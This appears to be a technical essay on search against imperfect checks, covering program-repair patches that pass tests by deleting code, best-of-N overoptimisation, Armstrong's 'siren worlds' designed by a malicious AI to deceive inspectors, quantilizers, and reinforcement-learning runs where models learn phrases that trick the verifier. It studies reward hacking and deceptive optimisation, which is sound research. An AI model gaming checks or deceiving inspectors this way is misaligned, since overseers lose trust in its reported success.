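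Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, takes running time into account as well as length. It runs all possible programs in rounds and checks their outputs. In round k, each program of length l, up to k bits, gets 2^(k − l) steps. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes in about round l + log2(t), and each round takes roughly twice as long as the one before. So the search returns the passing output whose program has the smallest sum of length and log2 of running time.

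Search works very well when the check is exact. When factoring a number, for example, the search can multiply the proposed factors and compare the product with the number. It takes at most a constant factor longer than the best factoring program, although that constant can be enormous.

With an imperfect check, the same procedure finds the false accept that takes the least computation to reach, if it takes less than any real solution. Suppose a shortcut is 20 bits long and takes 16 steps, while the shortest route to a real solution is 40 bits long and takes 1,024 steps. The search stops at the shortcut in round 24. It would have reached the solution in round 50, after about 67 million times as much computation. GenProg passed sorting tests with an empty list, and this procedure would too, because printing an empty list takes a shorter program and fewer steps than sorting.

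### Patches that pass by deleting code

Automated program repair is a good test of this argument because people have examined the accepted patches one by one. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. RSRepair, which replaced GenProg's evolutionary search with random search, reportedly fixed all 24 bugs its developers tried. A third system, AE, reportedly fixed 54 of the 105.

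In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches and compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch *plausible* if it gave correct outputs on every test input, then studied each plausible patch to see whether it actually fixed the bug.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
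|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plausible, but equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |

The last row includes patches that effectively delete code by making a function return early or the program exit. A few of these were correct, because removing code is the right fix for some bugs. GenProg correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs, RSRepair 2 of its 24, and AE 3 of the 105.

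Most of the patches did not produce the right outputs even on the original test inputs. The systems accepted them because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For the php interpreter, the script that ran the tests was written in php, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore change the script's result, and even a crash could count as a pass.

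The plausible patches were mostly wrong for a different reason. Often, the only test that used a feature was the one that triggered its bug, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One patch to libtiff removed a faulty check for integer overflow and brought back a known security hole. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Deletions are easy shortcuts because a single edit can remove a feature, whereas the developers' own fixes usually changed or added logic.

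Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how well deletion alone would work. It forces a branch to go one way, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three more complicated systems.

They also tried giving GenProg better tests. They repaired the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed each of its wrong patches, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After two more tests, it found none. Long and Rinard (2016) note in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* that eliminating the wrong patches took at most two additional tests per bug. That is far fewer than the counting bound would require, but the tests weren't random, since the researchers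 had written them to catch particular patches they had already seen.

The stronger tests removed the false accepts without producing any new correct patches. GenProg's search space may not have contained any for these bugs. A later system, SPR, has correct patches in its space for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's space. If the space contains no correct patch, the best a check can do is make the search return nothing. It's also possible that the space did contain correct patches and GenProg's search was too inefficient to find them.

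*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly found that, across 224 bugs in Java programs, adding automatically generated tests could change which patch the repair system returned but wasn't effective at turning a wrong patch into a correct one.

### Repairs judged by a second set of tests

Qi and colleagues had few enough patches to examine by hand. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) instead checked patches with a second set of tests, which made it possible to study many more bugs. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The assignments were simple, such as finding the median of three numbers.

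Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description. A tool called KLEE generated most of the other by looking for inputs that would exercise every branch of a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair (which the researchers call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) built patches using one set. The researchers then used the other set to check whether the patches overfit, meaning that they passed the tests used to build them but failed on other inputs.

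The patches often overfit, breaking behavior that the first set of tests didn't cover well. Sets of tests with higher coverage led to better patches, which is consistent with the counting argument. Each set had only six to ten tests. If e is 0.1, eight random tests let through up to 43% of bad candidates, although tests chosen to cover different cases should do better.

TrpAutoRepair did more damage to programs that already passed most of their tests, since these had little left to fix and more working code that a patch could break. It often left them worse than before. Trimming unnecessary changes from the patches didn't reduce overfitting, and combining several patches for the same bug helped only slightly.

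The students overfitted too. They couldn't see the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and find out how many tests each version passed. Neither repair tool overfitted significantly less than the students did. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the comparison may not hold for experienced developers.

### Making the search space larger

Smith and colleagues also tried giving the repair tools more source code to copy from, but this neither raised the repair rate nor reduced overfitting. Long and Rinard studied the size of the search space systematically, using SPR and Prophet, two repair systems they had built earlier. Both systems search the same space of small edits, such as changing the condition of an `if` statement or replacing one variable with another, but in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet ranks patches with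 a statistical model trained on fixes by human developers.

The study used 69 of GenProg's 105 bugs, leaving out 36 that turned out to be deliberate changes to the software. For each bug, Long and Rinard generated 16 versions of the search space. They varied how many suspicious statements the systems could edit, from 100 to 2,000, and whether they could write more complicated conditions or replacement expressions. The baseline was 200 statements with neither extension. Long and Rinard ran both systems for up to 12 hours on each of the 24 bugs for which at least one version contained a correct patch, and judged whether the patches that passed were correct. The correct patches were all small and matched the developers' fixes, so there was little doubt about which patches were correct.

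Correct patches were rare. For 45 of the 69 bugs, no version of the search space contained a correct patch, and no bug had more than four. Patches that passed the tests were much more common. In the baseline runs, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for programs other than php, but only 7 were correct, or about 1 in 366. For php it found 285, of which 18 were correct, or about 1 in 16.

The counting argument predicts the direction of this difference, because php has 8,471 tests and the other programs have between 12 and 773. The comparison isn't controlled, since the programs and bugs also differ. Even for php, some bugs had ten to a hundred times as many passing patches as correct ones.

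The largest search space had about 12 or 13 times as many candidate edits as the baseline. The table totals Long and Rinard's results for php and the other programs.

| | SPR, baseline | SPR, largest | Prophet, baseline | Prophet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| Correct patch was the first to pass | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong patch passed first | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
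| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet returned a correct patch for nine fewer. Some of this loss came from time limits rather than false accepts. Both systems had so many more candidates to test that they often ran out of time, and a longer limit would have changed those results.

One of the intermediate versions separates the two causes by keeping the limit of 200 statements and adding only the more complicated conditions. The space still has correct patches for the same 19 bugs, and Prophet found a passing patch for all of them in time. The total number of passing patches it found rose about fourfold, from 2,849 to 11,415. The number of bugs for which a correct patch passed first fell from 15 to 11, and for the other eight a wrong patch passed first. SPR's total of passing patches rose by about as much,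 but it still returned a correct patch for 11 bugs. Whether more false accepts reduce the number of correct results therefore depends on where they appear in the search order.

A smaller space wasn't better either. With only 100 statements, the space contained correct patches for 16 bugs, and Prophet returned a correct patch for 12 of them. None of the other 15 versions beat the baseline for either system. That may be partly because Long and Rinard had already used the baseline on these bugs, so its settings may suit them unusually well.

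Search order mattered a lot where the tests were weak. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who looks at the first ten passing patches for each bug and stops at the first correct one. For the programs other than php, the baseline space had correct patches for six bugs. The developer would find correct patches for five of these bugs in Prophet's order and four in SPR's, but only two or three on average in random order. For php, strong tests left so few wrong patches that the order hardly mattered. The developer would find 11 correct patches in Prophet's order and about 10 in a random order of the same patches.

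These ratios shouldn't be applied directly to current coding agents. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, treat them as specific to the systems that produced them. They add that sampling many patches from a language model raises the chance of finding a real fix, but also of finding a patch that passes only because the check is incomplete.

Long and Rinard concluded that repair systems need information beyond the tests, which Prophet takes from past human fixes. An older system, ClearView, learns from normal runs of a program which conditions always hold. When an attack breaks one of these conditions, ClearView proposes patches that restore it. In an evaluation on ten security holes in the Firefox browser, it closed nine, usually with one of its first three patches. These patches were meant to stop the attack and keep the browser running, which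 is easier than fixing the underlying bug. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct by the stricter standard of fixing the bug.

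## Taking the highest score instead of the first pass

When a check gives scores, best-of-N can pick the highest-scoring candidate instead of stopping at the first one that passes. Its success depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Even if most candidates that pass meet the intent, most of the top scorers may not.

Suppose a check scores 1,000 candidates from 0 to 10, and 100 of them are good:

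| Score | Good candidates | Bad candidates | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 7 to 9 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Below 7 | 38 | 862 | 4% |

If the user accepts anything that scores 7 or more, 62 of the 100 accepted candidates are good. But most candidates above 9 are bad, perhaps because the features that get a bad candidate past this check also give it an unusually high score. The next table shows what happens if the generator keeps producing this mixture and the share of good candidates is constant within each band.

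| Draws | Best-of-N returns a good candidate | First-pass search with a minimum score of 7 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 52% | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 62% |

With 30 draws, about three quarters of the batches contain no score of 9 or more, so the winner usually comes from the reliable middle band. With 1,000 draws, nearly every batch contains such a score, and the winner is bad four times out of five. First-pass search levels off at its precision of 62%, but best-of-N gets worse after about 30 draws.

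Iyengar proves that, in general, the chance that best-of-N returns a good candidate is the share of good candidates at the winning score, averaged over the scores that might win. As N grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so the chance of success approaches the share of good candidates there.

In his data, taking the highest-scoring answer sometimes works better than accepting or rejecting each answer, and sometimes worse. Weaver, one of the scores he tested, combines several weaker checks. Taking the highest Weaver score among 4 to 64 answers gave the right answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, the same method was right on about 43% of problems, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call per answer. On SWE-bench Verified, when the agent had at least two attempts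 per issue, taking the highest-scoring patch beat every acceptance threshold he tried.

A score can also look better than it is if a developer tests it on many problems at once. In the SWE-bench data, a randomly chosen correct patch outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time across all issues, but only 75% of the time when both patches were for the same issue. Patches for easy issues tended to score higher, which raises the first figure but doesn't help best-of-N, because best-of-N only compares patches for the same issue.

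### The accept curve near zero

Each minimum score defines a different pass-or-fail check. Raising the minimum lowers both the true-accept rate t and the false-accept rate f. Plotting t against f for every possible minimum gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The check accepts everything at the curve's top right and almost nothing at its bottom left.

The odds that an accepted candidate is good are (t/f) × p/(1 − p), as for any check. As the minimum rises and both rates shrink towards zero, the ratio t/f approaches the slope of the curve at its bottom-left end. Call this slope k. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that it determines the value the success rate tends to:

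```
limit of the success rate = kp / (kp + 1 − p)
```

First-pass search approaches this limit as the minimum score rises, and best-of-N approaches it as N grows. With a base rate of 10%, the success rate of both methods tends to 53% when the slope is 10 and 92% when it is 100. In the three-band example, the top band holds 2% of the good candidates and 0.9% of the bad ones, so the slope is 2.25 and the limit is 20%. The success rate can exceed the limit before approaching it, and in this example best-of-N reaches 52% at 30 draws. If some good candidates outscore every bad one, the limit is 100%.

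Dorner and colleagues also show that extra draws can lower the success of best-of-N only if the share of good candidates drops somewhere as the score rises, as it does above 9 in the example. Otherwise, the limit as N grows is also the most that success can reach.

Under the same condition, first-pass search does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. For example, with a perfect check and a base rate of 10%, best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time, because the other 35% of batches contain no good candidate. First-pass search also takes ten draws on average, but it always succeeds, because the draws saved in short searches can be used in longer ones. However, the length of any particular search is unpredictable, and the draws are harder to run in parallel.

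### What small trials can't reveal

With only two draws, the success of best-of-N depends on the base rate and one other number. This is A, the chance that a random good candidate outscores a random bad one:

```
success of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A
```

A is an average over the whole curve, so you can infer very little from it about the slope at the end. Two scores with the same A can have very different limits.

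Larger trials have the same problem. Suppose somebody changed the scores of one candidate in a million so that these candidates outranked all the others. A batch of 100 would contain one only 0.01% of the time, so a trial with up to 100 draws would look the same as before. A batch of ten million would almost certainly contain one, so its success rate would be nearly zero if the altered candidates were all bad and nearly 100% if they were all good.

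Dorner and colleagues prove that when the true limit is below 100%, a trial's results are compatible both with success eventually collapsing and with it eventually rising to 100%, however many draws the trial covers. Assuming that higher scores are never less reliable rules out a collapse, but the results still don't show whether success has already levelled off or will keep rising to 100%.

They saw some of this when they drew 1,000 answers to each of several questions from GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, and had language models score the answers. On one question, best-of-N had almost the same success rate with every scoring model for up to three draws, but the rates diverged after that. On the whole GSM8K test set, the small scoring model Qwen3-4B did as well as the much larger Qwen3-32B with few draws but fell behind with more.

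The formulas matched the simulated searches closely on individual questions. But the researchers estimated the curves from the same answers they used for the simulations, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the results from a small sample. Iyengar tried to forecast best-of-N on SWE-bench Verified, and a simple power-law curve beat his method. His forecast was very sensitive to the highest scores. When he replaced the measured distribution of those scores with a normal curve, a 5-point overestimate became a 7-point underestimate.

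### When quality comes in degrees

For many candidates, quality is a matter of degree. Suppose the check gives each candidate a score equal to its quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 on average. Since quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the winner's expected quality is about 2.3. This is the regressional effect in Goodhart's law, and it occurs even though no candidate has tampered with anything.

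*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives the general formula for normal distributions. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measures quality and score in standard deviations and writes ρ for the correlation between them:

```
expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected highest score
```

In this example ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The expected highest of 1,000 standard normal scores is 3.24, and multiplying the two gives 2.3 again. The table gives the score in its original units.

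| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Because of the error, the search needs 1,000 candidates to reach a quality of 2.3, whereas a perfect check would need only about 56. But quality keeps rising with N, so a user who doesn't mind drawing more candidates has no reason to stop.

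The same holds for the chance of meeting an intent. If the intent is a quality above 2, only 2.3% of all candidates meet it, but about 66% of those with a score of 4.6 do. This share approaches 100% as the score rises.

Correlation alone is a poor guide to real checks because it describes how well score and quality match across all candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports judges that ranked the best candidates well even though their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with quality.

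### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. For example, Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom looks roughly like a normal curve near the centre, but about one value in 200 is above 10. A standard normal distribution practically never produces a value that large.

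If the errors follow this distribution and quality is still normal, a high score means something quite different:

| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

A candidate that scores 30 is probably an ordinary one with a huge error, because enormous errors are far more common than enormous quality. The highest score among 1,000 candidates is typically about 27 here, and the expected quality of that candidate is only about 0.1. Searching more candidates would raise the winning score and lower the expected quality further.

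Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a search that accepts any candidate above a minimum score. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of an accepted candidate falls back to the average of all candidates as the minimum rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

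In the heavy-tailed case, the search ends up performing the same as picking a candidate at random. The winner would be worse than average only if high scores went with low quality, which independent errors don't produce.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score text. When the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 pieces of text written by a chat model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers then used an algorithm to search for text that Starling would score highly. They found only modest gains.

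This is mild evidence for light-tailed errors. The researchers measured scores rather than errors because they had no measure of true quality to subtract from the scores. They also say that error and quality probably aren't independent in practice, and that one kind of text with a very high score would be enough to change the result. A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score. This prevents a single enormous error from deciding the search, but most candidates at the cap may still be bad.

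### Overoptimisation in reward models

The best-known measurements of this problem come from the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the paper used one reward model as a "gold standard" instead. It trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels, then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

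The proxy score kept rising with more selection, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers called this overoptimisation. For best-of-N, they fitted the gain in gold score with a simple curve:

```
gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)
```

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the generator's usual ones, and it grows slowly with N. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score for other sizes. Larger generators started with better answers and gained less from selection, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

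The model with independent normal errors can't explain a fall in the gold score, because expected quality only rises in that model. Something else must have happened at high scores, such as errors becoming larger for unusual answers or being correlated with low quality. But the experiment measures disagreement between two reward models, and people might disagree with both.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats this kind of experiment with 8,192 answers per prompt and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The largest average gain in gold score at any amount of selection tried grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only about 40% over the whole range, so more training data helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution,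 especially in the tails, so formulas that assume normal scores are least reliable at the extremes, where a large best-of-N search makes its choice.

Best-of-N sometimes can't improve results much. On questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that when taking the most common answer had already reached the observed ceiling, using a scoring model didn't help and sometimes did significant harm. In other cases, having the scoring model answer the question directly was more accurate and took less compute. Selection was worthwhile mainly when there was still room to improve and the scoring model was clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family.

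### Siren worlds and the first acceptable world

Stuart Armstrong applies the same concern to a search over possible futures. He imagines a malicious AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who choose whether to bring one about. The AI designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible under every test the inspectors have but hides terrible things where they won't look. Armstrong then points out that if such a world is possible, a search over all possible worlds can find it even if no one designed it to deceive.

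He adds a more ordinary case, which he calls marketing worlds. Nobody has hidden anything in them, but everything about them serves to impress the inspector. For instance, people there might constantly announce how happy they are, while people in a truly good world would spend their time on other things. A truly good world is therefore unlikely to get the highest score. Adding inspections doesn't solve this, because the winner is then whichever world looks best across all of them.

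Armstrong proposes searching less hard. An inspector could choose at random among the acceptable worlds, or consider only the roughly 33 million futures that can follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested taking the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than taking the best of a limited sample.

Suppose one world in 1,000 is good and passes inspection, one in a million is a siren world, and the rest fail. A siren world always gets the highest score if the batch contains one.

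| Worlds drawn | Best-of-N returns a good world | Best-of-N returns a siren world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |

The best batch size is about 6,900, which gives a good world about 99.2% of the time. First-pass search with no limit on draws gives one 99.9% of the time and needs only about 1,000 draws on average. The inspector also has to know how rare siren worlds are to choose the best batch size, but not to use first-pass search.

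The 99.9% comes entirely from the assumption that good worlds are 1,000 times as common as siren worlds. If the two were equally common, the first world to pass the check would be a siren world half the time. One reply to Armstrong noted that limiting the search doesn't change the ratio of acceptable to deceptive worlds. Another suggested that deceptive worlds might be more common. A world run by an AI whose values are slightly wrong could look excellent to an inspector, and such AIs may be easier to build than ones with the right values. In that case, the first world to pass the check would usually be a bad one.

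Critics also questioned whether the highest-scoring world is worse than an average acceptable one. The difference between looking good and being good doesn't by itself make the top scorer bad. If score and quality were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top scorer would on average be as good as any other. With normally distributed errors, it would be much better. In that model, the first candidate to score above 2 has an expected quality of 1.3, compared with 2.3 for the highest scorer of 1,000.

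Armstrong's advice therefore works only if high scores are less reliable than ordinary passing scores. This is plausible if impressing the inspector uses up resources that could have made the world better, or if something is deliberately trying to deceive. The opposite, which Armstrong also considers, is plausible too. Hiding misery behind a happy surface takes extra machinery, so making a world happy may be the easier way to make it look happy.

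The share of good worlds also depends on how the search draws them. Futures that follow from realistic human decisions reflect what people want, so more of them should be good than in a random sample of everything possible. Armstrong's example with 25 decisions relies on this, and he adds the condition that none of the decisions hands control to an AI that is trying to please the inspector.

### How much a pass can multiply the harm

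A user who doesn't know how many candidates are deceptive can still cap the damage if the generator is fairly safe to begin with. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a design based on this idea, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the options in a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best.

The bound behind it needs only a few lines. Let P(c) be the chance that the generator proposes candidate c, and let cost(c) be the harm it would do, which is never negative. The check accepts a random candidate with probability s. Once a candidate has passed, the chance that it is c is P(c)/s if c passes the check, and zero otherwise. So:

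```
expected cost after a pass = (sum of P(c) × cost(c) over candidates that pass) / s
                           ≤ (sum of P(c) × cost(c) over all candidates) / s
                           = (expected cost of a random candidate) / s
```

The inequality holds because adding the candidates that fail can only increase the sum. First-pass search therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 1/s, regardless of what the check looks for or why harmful candidates pass it. For a quantilizer, s is q, so choosing from the top 1% multiplies expected harm by at most 100.

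*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that 1/s is also the average number of draws until a candidate passes. A search that needs 100 draws on average can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 100. The paper also describes a search that sometimes returns a candidate that failed the check, which keeps the average increase in a candidate's probability below a chosen limit.

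Best-of-N has a similar bound. A particular candidate is at most N times as likely to appear among N draws as in one, so the search's expected harm is at most N times that of a single draw, and there is no guarantee if N is unlimited. A best-of-100 search has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q at 1%.

The siren-world example reaches the first-pass bound exactly. A random draw is a siren world once in a million times, and the check passes about one world in 1,000. The first world to pass is a siren world about once in 1,000 times, or about 1,000 times as often as a random draw. If the check rejected 99% of siren worlds, this would fall to about one in 100,000, but the bound would stay the same because it also covers checks that catch none of them.

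When very few candidates pass, the bound may allow almost any amount of harm. The table assumes that one random candidate in a million would cause a catastrophe.

| Share of candidates that pass | Chance of catastrophe after a pass, at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 |

In the last row, a pass is as rare as a catastrophic candidate, so every candidate that passes could be catastrophic. People usually need long searches because good candidates are rare, and a strict check then passes very few candidates. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the hardest problems. Even when passes are extremely rare, the guarantee can still help if catastrophic candidates are much rarer.

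The bound also requires an estimate of how harmful a random candidate is. A thousand harmless samples wouldn't rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a million draws, so the estimate has to come from knowledge of how the generator works or from a long record of similar choices. The risk also accumulates over repeated searches. If each of 1,000 searches has a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is one. The calculation uses the same P(c) for every draw, so it doesn't cover a generator that changes what it proposes after seeing which candidates passed.

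## Searches that learn from the check's verdicts

The false-accept rate, f, is an average over the mistakes a generator makes. Suppose 99% of a generator's wrong answers are ordinary slips, which the check always rejects, and 1% contain a phrase that makes the check accept them. Then f is 1%. If the generator learns to put the phrase in every answer, f rises to 100%, even though the check hasn't changed. Only an adaptive search can cause this, and the best-studied example is reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward.

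### One round of training

For this kind of training, developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each answer's reward of 1 or 0 with the rewards of the model's other answers to the same question, which gives the answer an *advantage*:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

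Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right, one is wrong but contains the phrase, and five are ordinary wrong answers. The check accepts the two right answers and the wrong one that contains the phrase. The average reward is 0.375, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as it reinforces each right answer.

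On a harder question, the false accept might be the only one of the eight to pass. Its advantage is then 2.65, so training pushes the model most strongly toward a false accept when good candidates are scarcest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small coding models against weak program tests. In 12% to 14% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program was a false accept.

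The next batch comes from the updated model, so it contains the phrase more often, and the check rewards the phrase again. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, GRPO ends with a higher success rate than the starting model had. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so false accepts count as successes.

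A simple model shows how quickly a search can learn to use the phrase. Suppose ordinary attempts are right 20% of the time and pass only when they are right, while answers with the phrase always pass and are always wrong. In each round, the weight of each kind of answer grows by a factor of 2 raised to its pass rate. The odds that an answer uses the phrase then grow by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, per round.

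| Rounds | Answers with the phrase | Answers that pass | Answers that are right | False-accept rate f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% | 6% | 76% |
| 15 | 98% | 98% | 0.5% | 98% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement.

The model leaves out that ordinary attempts usually get better during training too. If they are right with probability s, the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of 2^(1 − s) per round, which is close to 1 once s is high. A model trained this way therefore gains little from the phrase if it quickly learns to solve the questions.

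A phrase's starting share also affects how long it takes to spread. A phrase that starts in 1% of answers takes about 8 rounds to reach half of all answers. One that starts in one answer in a million is 10,000 times rarer but takes about 25 rounds, only three times as long. However, a real run draws a limited number of answers, and training can't reward a phrase that the model never writes. In a run of 128,000 answers, the one-in-a-million phrase has only a 12% chance of appearing at all.

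### Random errors

If a check errs at random, a good answer earns an average reward of t and a bad one earns f. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, so the training signal favouring good answers is proportional to t − f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, that signal is 60% as strong as with a perfect check. Because the errors are random, the model can raise its pass rate only by being right more often.

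*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how the sign of t − f affects training. When t − f is positive, wrong answers disappear over time, and the check's errors mainly slow learning. When it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. When it is negative, wrong answers eventually replace right ones.

Anyone who knows t and f can also correct the reward by replacing r with (r − f)/(t − f). In the example, a pass then earns 1.17 and a fail −0.5, so a good answer earns 1 on average and a bad one earns 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two corrections based on known or estimated error rates, and both improved training. But this correction wouldn't stop a model from exploiting a phrase that always passes, because each answer that used it would earn 1.17, more than a good answer earns on average.

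Experiments support the theory only roughly. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still went from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although t − f was still 0.4. Random errors also somewhat reduce final accuracy when training stops after a fixed number of steps, because the model learns more slowly and may not have caught up.

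### Errors planted on purpose

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and exploitable errors by planting them in an exact check. The questions were sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always determine whether an answer was really right. The researchers trained two models for 500 steps on 256 answers per step without repeating a question, then tested each on 500 new questions.

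| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% right | 16.2% right |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
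| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Under the loose numerical check, f rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every answer passed, so the answers in a group nearly always had equal rewards and advantages of zero, and learning stalled at what the researchers call a plateau. The model was still well above its starting point, because learning to get close also made it exactly right more often.

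The two words had such different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Models trained on "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. The check rewarded these responses, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues ran a separate training run for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Before training, they measured how often the model used each phrase and whether answers with the phrase were better or worse than average under the exact check. They call the second quantity *conditional advantage*. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

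| Accepted phrase | Answers using it before training | Conditional advantage | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to appear in good answers caused a plateau whether they were common or rare. The common phrase that tended to appear in bad answers caused a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions and never gave an answer. The model did not learn to use "let me verify" and learned about as well as with an exact check. It probably improved at arithmetic before it could learn to use the phrase, since learning to answer correctly also made the phrase less common. Most phrases were tested in only one run, and all of them initially appeared in 5% to 15% of answers, so the boundary between common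 and rare is rough.

The models ignored some other errors too:

- When the check accepted "python" only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was nearly as fast as normal. A trick that works half the time is worth less than an ordinary attempt once the model gets more than half the questions right. At 80%, training was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had training in following instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so f stayed at zero. This didn't make it safer in general. It did worse than the base models with "Certainly", and it collapsed under most versions of the loose numerical check.
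- When the check accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, f mostly stayed below 30%, because length is hard to control precisely. The models learned more slowly but recovered. The exception was a range near 300 tokens (word pieces), which was close to the length their answers tended towards anyway.

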